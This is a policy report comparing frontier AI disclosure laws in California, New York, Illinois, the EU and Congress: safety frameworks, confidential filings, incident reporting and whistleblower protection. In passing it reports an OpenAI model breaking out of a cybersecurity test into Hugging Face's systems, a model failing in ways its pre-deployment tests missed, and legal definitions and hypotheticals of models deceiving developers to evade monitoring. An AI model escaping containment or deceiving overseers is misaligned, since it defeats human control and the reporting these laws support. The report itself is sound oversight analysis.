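# Public disclosure and confidential reporting in frontier AI law: published safety frameworks, regulator filings and whistleblower protection

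## What do AI developers know that outsiders do not, and how can it get out?

Frontier AI laws cover the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The American laws leave most engineering decisions to the companies and focus on getting safety information out of them. A developer may have to publish that information or file it confidentially with a regulator, and an employee may be able to report it under a law that bars the company from retaliating. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, the European Union has rules under its AI Act, and Congress has several proposals before it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

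### Models, risks and paperwork

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines the term by the amount of computing used in training. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year.

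SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Bad medical advice from a model would probably fall outside this definition, even if it hurt thousands of people.

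Developers write two main kinds of document about such risks. A safety framework applies to all of a company's frontier models and sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what result counts as crossing a threshold, and what the company will do if that happens. A system card (or model card) covers one model. The developer publishes it at release, giving its own account of the tests, their results, and how it followed the framework for that model. Under SB 53, a system card can serve as the "transparency report" that the law requires.

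### What only the developer sees

Even with these documents online, outsiders see rather little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes some developers as highly transparent, but reports that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies build, test and safeguard most advanced models, especially those used only in-house.

Unreleased models are the clearest example of what only developers know, because developers normally publish a system card when they release a model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing Astra, because they had no access to it. OpenAI also acknowledged in the statement that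 the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability.

Companies also use unreleased models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly using highly capable models to automate their own AI research, with limited external oversight. It groups the information that developers should disclose about this use into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies may assess internal systems less systematically than the ones they release, and so find problems only after something has failed. That was a conjecture in April 2025, and practice may have changed since. The possibility matters for disclosure laws because they cannot obtain test results that a developer never produced.

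Developers also know about failed tests and near misses. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes one such episode. While making limited use of a model built for long-running tasks, OpenAI staff saw failures of a kind that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. An outsider would have wanted to know both that the model misbehaved and that the tests had missed it. The second fact is arguably more important, because a system card reports test results, and its readers cannot see what the tests fail to catch.

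OpenAI published that account itself. If it hadn't, the law might not have forced it to disclose the incident. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state. Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to report a near miss under SB 53 if it hurt nobody and involved no such deception.

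Departures from a company's own framework are the hardest thing for outsiders to see, for example when a team skips a test to meet a launch date or an executive waives a safeguard. The published framework looks the same whether or not the company follows it. In early October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports published with each major launch. He wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", in an essay quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. His complaint there is about culture, and he does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular rule, but few people were better placed to compare the published reports with the work behind them.

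### Four ways out

Publication is the most familiar route, and it makes information available to everyone, including regulators, competitors and anyone looking for a weakness to exploit. When publication is voluntary, the company decides what to include. A statute can require the document to cover certain topics, but the company still writes the text, and under SB 53 it may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

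Companies also write their own confidential filings, but only a regulator reads them. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use. The developer writes each summary on a subject set by law. SB 53 exempts these filings from the state's public-records act because, the legislature reasoned, they may contain material that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". A developer can presumably be franker when its rivals can't read what it writes. But outsiders can't tell whether the filing was any good, or whether the officials who received it did anything.

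When an employee reports a problem, the employee rather than the company chooses what to disclose. Whistleblower laws set out whom the employee can safely tell. Under SB 53, these are the state Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem. New York's Attorney General has also opened a confidential portal and urged people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to use it, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. Employees may see only part of a problem, or misjudge it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies have another worry, that the more people a law protects, the more of them might use it unfairly or expose trade secrets.

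Employees can lose their jobs over whom they tell. At the start of October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, accusing them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* carried the story along with OpenAI's reply that the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. OpenAI did not identify the information, so outsiders cannot judge whether this was whistleblowing. But SB 53's whistleblower clause does not name outside safety organisations as recipients of disclosures.

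The remaining route is inspection, in which a specialist firm or a government institute tests the model. The evaluator reaches its own findings, though usually within limits on access and time that the developer has agreed to. The contract determines whether those findings go only to the company, to a government, or to the public through the system card. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. Illinois has made outside evaluation mandatory, while California's law and the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act only require developers to disclose whether they used any.

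### Three weeks in 2024

Much of the current legislation goes back to events between the middle of May and early June 2024.

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary safety commitments by 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company chose them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

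The Seoul text already divided information by audience. Its seventh paragraph committed companies to public transparency except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Companies were still supposed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, more detailed information that they could not publish. The weakness was that each company judged for itself what was disproportionate and what was appropriate to share. CSIS puts the eventual number of signatories at 20. By September 2025, California's legislature was writing into SB 53 that publishing frameworks had become industry practice, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

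The Seoul commitments contain no protection for whistleblowers. Within a few days of the commitments, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the exit agreement at OpenAI, one of the signatories, forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Departing staff had to sign to keep their equity, much of which had already vested, meaning that they had earned it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes further Vox reporting that in two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that it could prevent him from selling it.

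Most people signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then reported on leaked documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Press coverage brought about these changes without an order from any regulator.

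Kokotajlo was one of 13 signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six, all from OpenAI, stayed anonymous. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the limits of their systems, the adequacy of their protective measures and the level of risk. They said companies have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They asked companies to drop bans on risk-related criticism, support open criticism, and set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who makes confidential risk information public after other processes have failed.

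The signatories offered few concrete allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the press coverage, that Microsoft had inadequately tested a version of GPT-4 before releasing it in Bing. Microsoft denied this. The signatories may have had little more to tell, or, as Platformer suggested, agreements with their employers may have forbidden them to say more.

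The letter's legal argument has held up better than its allegations. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. A bank employee who uncovers fraud can point to the statute the bank has broken, but an AI researcher who thought in 2024 that a model was too dangerous to release often could not have pointed to any violation. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. Federal law does protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but under that standard it covers only government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of violations,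 though New York is an exception, so the signatories' complaint still holds for most of the country.

Lawmakers can close such a gap by protecting reports of danger even when no law has been broken, or by making more of the dangerous conduct unlawful, so that employees who report it are reporting a violation. SB 53 does some of each. It protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an employee can report a skipped safeguard as a breach of law. Publishing the framework gives employees a standard to report against, and their reports can reveal breaches that publication alone would not. A California Assembly committee soon quoted the letter at the start of its analysis of SB 1047, the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

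### Public, regulator, both or neither

One way to compare the laws is by who receives the information, regardless of who wrote it. A published safety framework reaches both the public and the regulator. A summary that a developer files with Cal OES reaches only officials, as does a complaint made through the New York portal. An essay that an employee publishes after resigning reaches the public directly, and officials learn of it at the same time.

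Some information reaches neither the public nor regulators. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, but not to send it to anyone. It also requires large developers to run an internal channel where employees can report safety concerns anonymously. Those reports go to the company's officers and directors, and they stay inside the company unless someone chooses to disclose them outside it.

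## Which laws require publication, and which rely on insiders?

Most of these laws combine methods. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to publish safety documents and file other information with the state, and they protect employees who report problems. New York's RAISE Act has similar publication and filing duties but no whistleblower clause, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. The European Union relies mainly on filings to its regulator, the AI Office. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), a Senate bill that Congress has not passed, is the only one that relies on insiders alone.

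The table is based on the legal texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote RAISE; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*; and the U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), as introduced. The European row is based on the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act.

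| Law | Status and start | Who is covered | Published framework | Report at release | Confidential filing | Incident reporting | Whistleblower clause | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, from large developers | Yes; risk summaries from large developers only | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, from large developers to Cal OES | To Cal OES within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Yes, for covered employees | $1 million per violation |
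| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; starts 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Yes, from large developers | As in California | Same summaries, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | To that office within 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | None; existing law continues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
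| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; starts 1 January 2027, framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds | Yes, from large developers, from 2028 | As in California | Same summaries, to the state emergency management agency | To that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Yes, for covered employees | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; model duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Code: a summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Code: a summary, on the same condition | Code: full framework and a report on each model, to the AI Office | To the AI Office without undue delay; Code: within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, through the EU Whistleblower Directive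 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal S. 1792 | Introduced 15 May 2025; not law | Almost any employer; protects current and former employees and contractors | No | No | No | No | Yes; this is the whole bill | No fine; reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

### Three states, nearly one text

The three state laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and list of critical safety incidents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they are in practice a national standard, because developers will run the same models in those states as everywhere else.

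When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill as drafted would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning RAISE with California's law. The amending act replaces the entire original article with a new one that largely uses the wording of California's law.

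New York's legislative findings are mostly the same as California's, but New York's legislators left out the sentence describing whistleblower protections and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency", while keeping the sentences on either side of it. New York's new article also has no whistleblower section. It does preserve rights and remedies under existing law, so whistleblower protection comes from the state's general labour law.

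New York officials have more room than California's to add reporting and publication duties later. The office that administers RAISE may consider adding such duties by regulation, such as requiring developers to provide information after a critical safety incident or to send their frameworks directly to the office. The only regulations SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES write are those recognising equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. New York could therefore require much more disclosure without new legislation, which California would probably need.

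New York and Illinois, unlike California, also require a statement of ownership. Before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, it must file its name, addresses, contacts and major owners. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one must list only holders of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. A company that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day.

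Both states must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Californians have no such list, so to work out whether SB 53's heavier duties apply to a company, they may have to piece together its revenue, its affiliates' revenue and the computing power used to train its models. Some of these figures are known only to the company.

### When each duty starts

Under the amended text, RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 3 substitutes that date for the original start, which was ninety days after the bill became law. Secondary sources disagree about the date, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027. It also includes audits among the Act's obligations, but the new article requires none.

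Illinois's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, when its ownership statement and whistleblower clause begin to apply. The published framework and annual independent audit are not required until 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

The Illinois text gives no start date for the report at release, so the requirement presumably applies from 2027 as well. In 2027, a large developer would then have to summarise risk assessments done under its framework, although Illinois wouldn't yet require it to have one. The gap shouldn't matter much, since SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, the start date Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gave when the governor signed it.

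In December 2026, developers are subject to California's SB 53 and the EU's law, while the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Of the American laws, only SB 53 can therefore be judged on its performance in 2026. No state had a 72-hour reporting deadline in force when an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems in July.

From January, the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will probably matter more than California's. Suppose a developer finds on 3 March that a model has been deceiving it to get round monitoring, in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. SB 53 gives the developer until 18 March to tell Cal OES. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so the report could be due by 6 March. By then the developer will have written the report for New York, and will have little reason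 to wait another twelve days to send it to California.

### Who is covered, and who can be fined

The state laws require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents and to publish a basic report when it releases a model that includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. They also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments in the release report and file summaries about internal use.

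The fines, however, apply only to large developers. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue has raised enough money to train a model above the threshold. If one of its models caused a critical safety incident, SB 53 would require it to tell Cal OES, but the law's penalty clause would not apply if it failed to do so. The penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same limit. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", which is reasonable enough, but this start-up would be small and at the frontier. An independent start-up might escape the fines in this way, but one controlled by a big technology company would not, because affiliates' revenue counts towards the total.

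California's legislators seem to have expected the definitions to become outdated. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes to the legislature, but it can't make the changes itself.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and all three states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

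State attorneys general enforce the publication and filing duties, and only they can sue for the penalties. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or file a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement, or failing to follow its own framework. In California, the fine depends on severity but is capped at $1 million for each of these violations. The same cap applies to a missing document and to the most serious concealment of an incident.

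These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's 3% cap would allow a fine of $600 million against the larger company. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a company that broke its framework repeatedly might face several penalties. Even so, a company with $20 billion in revenue seems very unlikely to change a launch date to avoid them. It would probably worry more about bad publicity or a dispute with the Attorney General.

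S. 1792 has no fine, but its remedies could cost an employer as much as California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. A researcher who earned $500,000 a year and spent a year out of work after an unlawful dismissal would be owed that amount in double back pay, plus interest, damages and legal costs. The money would go to the researcher instead of the state.

### Europe's filings and the federal insider bill

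The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. Its presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. But much of what SB 53 requires a large developer to publish goes to the AI Office instead. Companies that follow the Code of Practice send the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information first. (The Act does require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but that tells readers little about catastrophic risk.)

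A company can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025. It must still evaluate its models for systemic risk, reduce those risks and report serious incidents, because the Act itself imposes these duties. It must also show the AI Office some other way that it complies. When a large developer's complete safety framework is available online, this is therefore due more to California law than to EU law, or else to the company's own choice.

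Like New York, the EU relies on general law to protect AI whistleblowers. The AI Act contains no detailed protections of its own, but a short article applies the EU's general Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. New York's AI law has no such link, so employees there have to know about the general labour law.

S. 1792 has the broadest coverage in the table. It has no computing threshold or revenue test, and it would apply to nearly any business that pays employees or contractors. It would protect reports about AI made to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company. But it would not require companies to disclose anything routinely, so officials would learn more than they do now only if someone at a company came forward.

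The bill also gives less certain protection to employees who report breaches of state law. One kind of "AI violation" it covers is a breach of federal law, but a developer that skipped a test promised in its published framework would be breaking California law. An employee who reported this to a federal agency would have to rely on the bill's other ground, that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. That might be easy to argue for a test of bioweapons capability and much harder for a late document. A federal publication law would remove the difficulty by bringing the framework under federal law too, and Congress has been considering one.

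### Bills still pending in December 2026

Michigan and Massachusetts also have frontier AI bills. Michigan's H.B. 4668, introduced in June 2025, combines published safety protocols with outside audits and whistleblower protection. Neither it nor Massachusetts's S. 2630 had become law when Illinois became the third state to enact such a law in July 2026. Both legislatures' two-year sessions end around the new year, after which unpassed bills must be reintroduced. California's SB 53 and the Illinois act override local rules within their own states, so a city such as San Francisco can't add its own catastrophic-risk requirements.

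Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced S. 1792 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. He also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. The bill has no clause overriding state law, so California's and Illinois's protections would continue alongside it.

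The proposals that would override state law come from the House. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. In return, the draft would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

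The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its authors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. That bill is before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bills could be combined for a floor vote in December.

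The FRONTIER Act would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could license the reviewers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state laws expressly gives officials that power.

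It is less clear whether the FRONTIER Act would override state law by itself. Saxena places the override in Title I of the discussion draft and describes the FRONTIER Act as a possible replacement for the state rules. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which probably requires the two bills to pass together. If they did, the whistleblower clauses in SB 53 and the Illinois act might also be overridden, because they are part of frontier AI laws. New York's labour law seems more likely to survive, because it doesn't regulate how anyone builds a model. New York employees might then keep a protection that Californians had lost, although without RAISE they would have fewer violations to report.

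Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz are leading separate talks in the Senate with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 16 September, WLRN listed their proposal as announced but not yet introduced, so there was no bill text to show whether it would override state law.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, which has made all of this harder to predict. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that it was unclear what shape any AI legislation would take and that the states might move faster. S. 1792 and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but Grassley, Obernolte, Thune and Cruz will be in the minority.

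State legislators have already planned for a federal law that doesn't override theirs. California and New York let a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has recognised, though New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois goes further, because following a recognised federal standard would count as complying with the Illinois act itself, to the extent that the developer meets the standard. But Illinois can recognise a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits.

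## What must developers publish, and what does it reveal?

SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework covering all its frontier models and a transparency report for each model it releases. The law is fairly specific about which subjects these documents must address but sets almost no standards for how well they must address them.

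### Ten topics for a framework

Under the text in AGORA, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten things:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
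3. applying safeguards according to the results
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from tampering and theft
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
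9. governing itself so that all of this actually happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get round oversight.

SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill passed. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A company that never hires outside evaluators could presumably address the fifth topic by saying so.

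The second topic matters most, because the developer chooses its own thresholds. One company might treat a model as dangerous once it can help a novice make a known pathogen, while another might wait until it can help an expert design a new one. SB 53 allows either threshold, so one company could treat a model as dangerous when the other would not, even if their models had identical test results. Readers can at least see where each company set its threshold, if the company describes it clearly.

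The sixth topic gives developers some control over their other publication duty. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the phrase, and each developer must explain how it decides which changes qualify. A company that upgrades a model every month could say that only a new round of large-scale training counts. The Attorney General might disagree, but in the meantime the public would get one report for a year of upgrades.

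California could ask for more detail in safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail among the choices facing the state, and predicts that early choices will shape how California manages AI risks for years. But Cal OES has no express power to write rules on framework detail, so a request for more would probably have to come through guidance or a new statute. New York may get more detailed frameworks before California does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes the frameworks required by New York's RAISE Act as more detailed than California's.

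SB 53 also binds developers to the frameworks they publish, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A developer that promises to run a specific test before every release breaks the law if it skips the test once. Promising to test "as appropriate" carries much less legal risk, though it tells the public less.

There is one hint that this is happening. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded Anthropic's older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy instead of the new document because the older one was more comprehensive. This is evidence from only one company, and the compliance document may have had a narrower purpose.

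### When a company changes its mind

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification, so a developer could presumably justify dropping a commitment by saying that its competitors haven't made it either.

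The 30 days could also let a developer release a model under rules it hasn't yet published. Suppose it raises a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March that the old threshold would have stopped, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. For three weeks, anyone checking the model's report against the public framework would be using the wrong document. The statute doesn't clearly forbid this, although the Attorney General could argue that the framework on the website binds the developer until it publishes another.

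Companies have not reliably explained changes to their safety frameworks voluntarily. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between framework versions without clear justification, and that without change logs outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. They also report that xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft thresholds in cybersecurity tests. SB 53 would require a large developer to publish a reason for making that change to a framework already in force under the law.

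SB 53 allows a developer to weaken or withdraw a promise to pause development, as long as it tells the public that it has done so and why. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated such commitments, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies.

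### The report at release

Developers must publish the transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. SB 53 defines deploying as making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of third parties, so a release to a few selected customers counts. Giving the model to an outside firm mainly for testing doesn't count, and neither does using it in-house, even for months. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments for internal models, but the legislature moved these into the confidential filings to Cal OES.

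Every frontier developer, large or small, must include seven things:

- the address of its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use.

A start-up could fit all of this on half a page, and nobody reading it would learn whether the model was dangerous.

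Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments under their frameworks, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. These additions are much more useful, but their value depends on what the framework requires. If a framework doesn't call for testing whether a model can sabotage its own monitoring, the developer may have no such assessment to summarise. METR reads the matching provisions in Illinois as requiring the assessments to take place, since a company can't report the outcome of a test it never ran. Even on that reading, the duty covers only assessments that the company's own framework calls for.

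The clearest gain over voluntary publication is that developers must publish a report, and must do so on time. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A large developer that did the same in California today would break the law on the day of release.

### Redactions and omissions

Developers may redact either document when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version. A developer might write, for example, that it had removed two pages of biological-weapons test questions because the questions could help someone build a weapon. Readers would then know that the test existed and which part of it was missing.

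SB 53 requires this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it may be incomplete or vague for the most sensitive passages. The developer must keep the full text for five years, which would help a later investigator but not readers at the time of release.

However, developers may rarely need to redact anything, because the law requires summaries of risk assessments, and summaries leave things out. A developer that condenses a 200-page assessment into three pages doesn't have to describe or justify what it omitted. A company with an awkward result would be better off omitting it than redacting it, since readers would see the redaction and could ask about it. SB 53 separately prohibits omissions that make the report materially misleading, but a summary can comply with that rule and still be uninformative.

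### Europe's conditional summaries

Under the EU Code of Practice, the public gets summaries of the framework and model reports only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers publication in a single paragraph, Measure 10.2, which doesn't say who decides what is necessary. Presumably the company decides first, and the AI Office can object.

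Where publication is necessary, the summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safety and security mitigations. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and material that would undermine those mitigations. Unlike SB 53, Measure 10.2 doesn't require the company to describe what it removed, and sets no deadline for publication.

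The Code also exempts a company from publishing a summary of a model report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and from publishing a summary of its framework if all its models meet that description. One kind of reference model has been through the full risk assessment and has a report at the AI Office. Another was already on the market when the Code came out. Both must meet further conditions.

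If a company substantially upgrades a model without making it any more dangerous than the reference model, it has to publish a new transparency report in California, but in Europe the Code doesn't require it to publish anything. The European approach makes some sense, because a report on a model that adds no new risk probably isn't very interesting. But the public has to take the company's word, and perhaps the AI Office's, that the risk hasn't increased.

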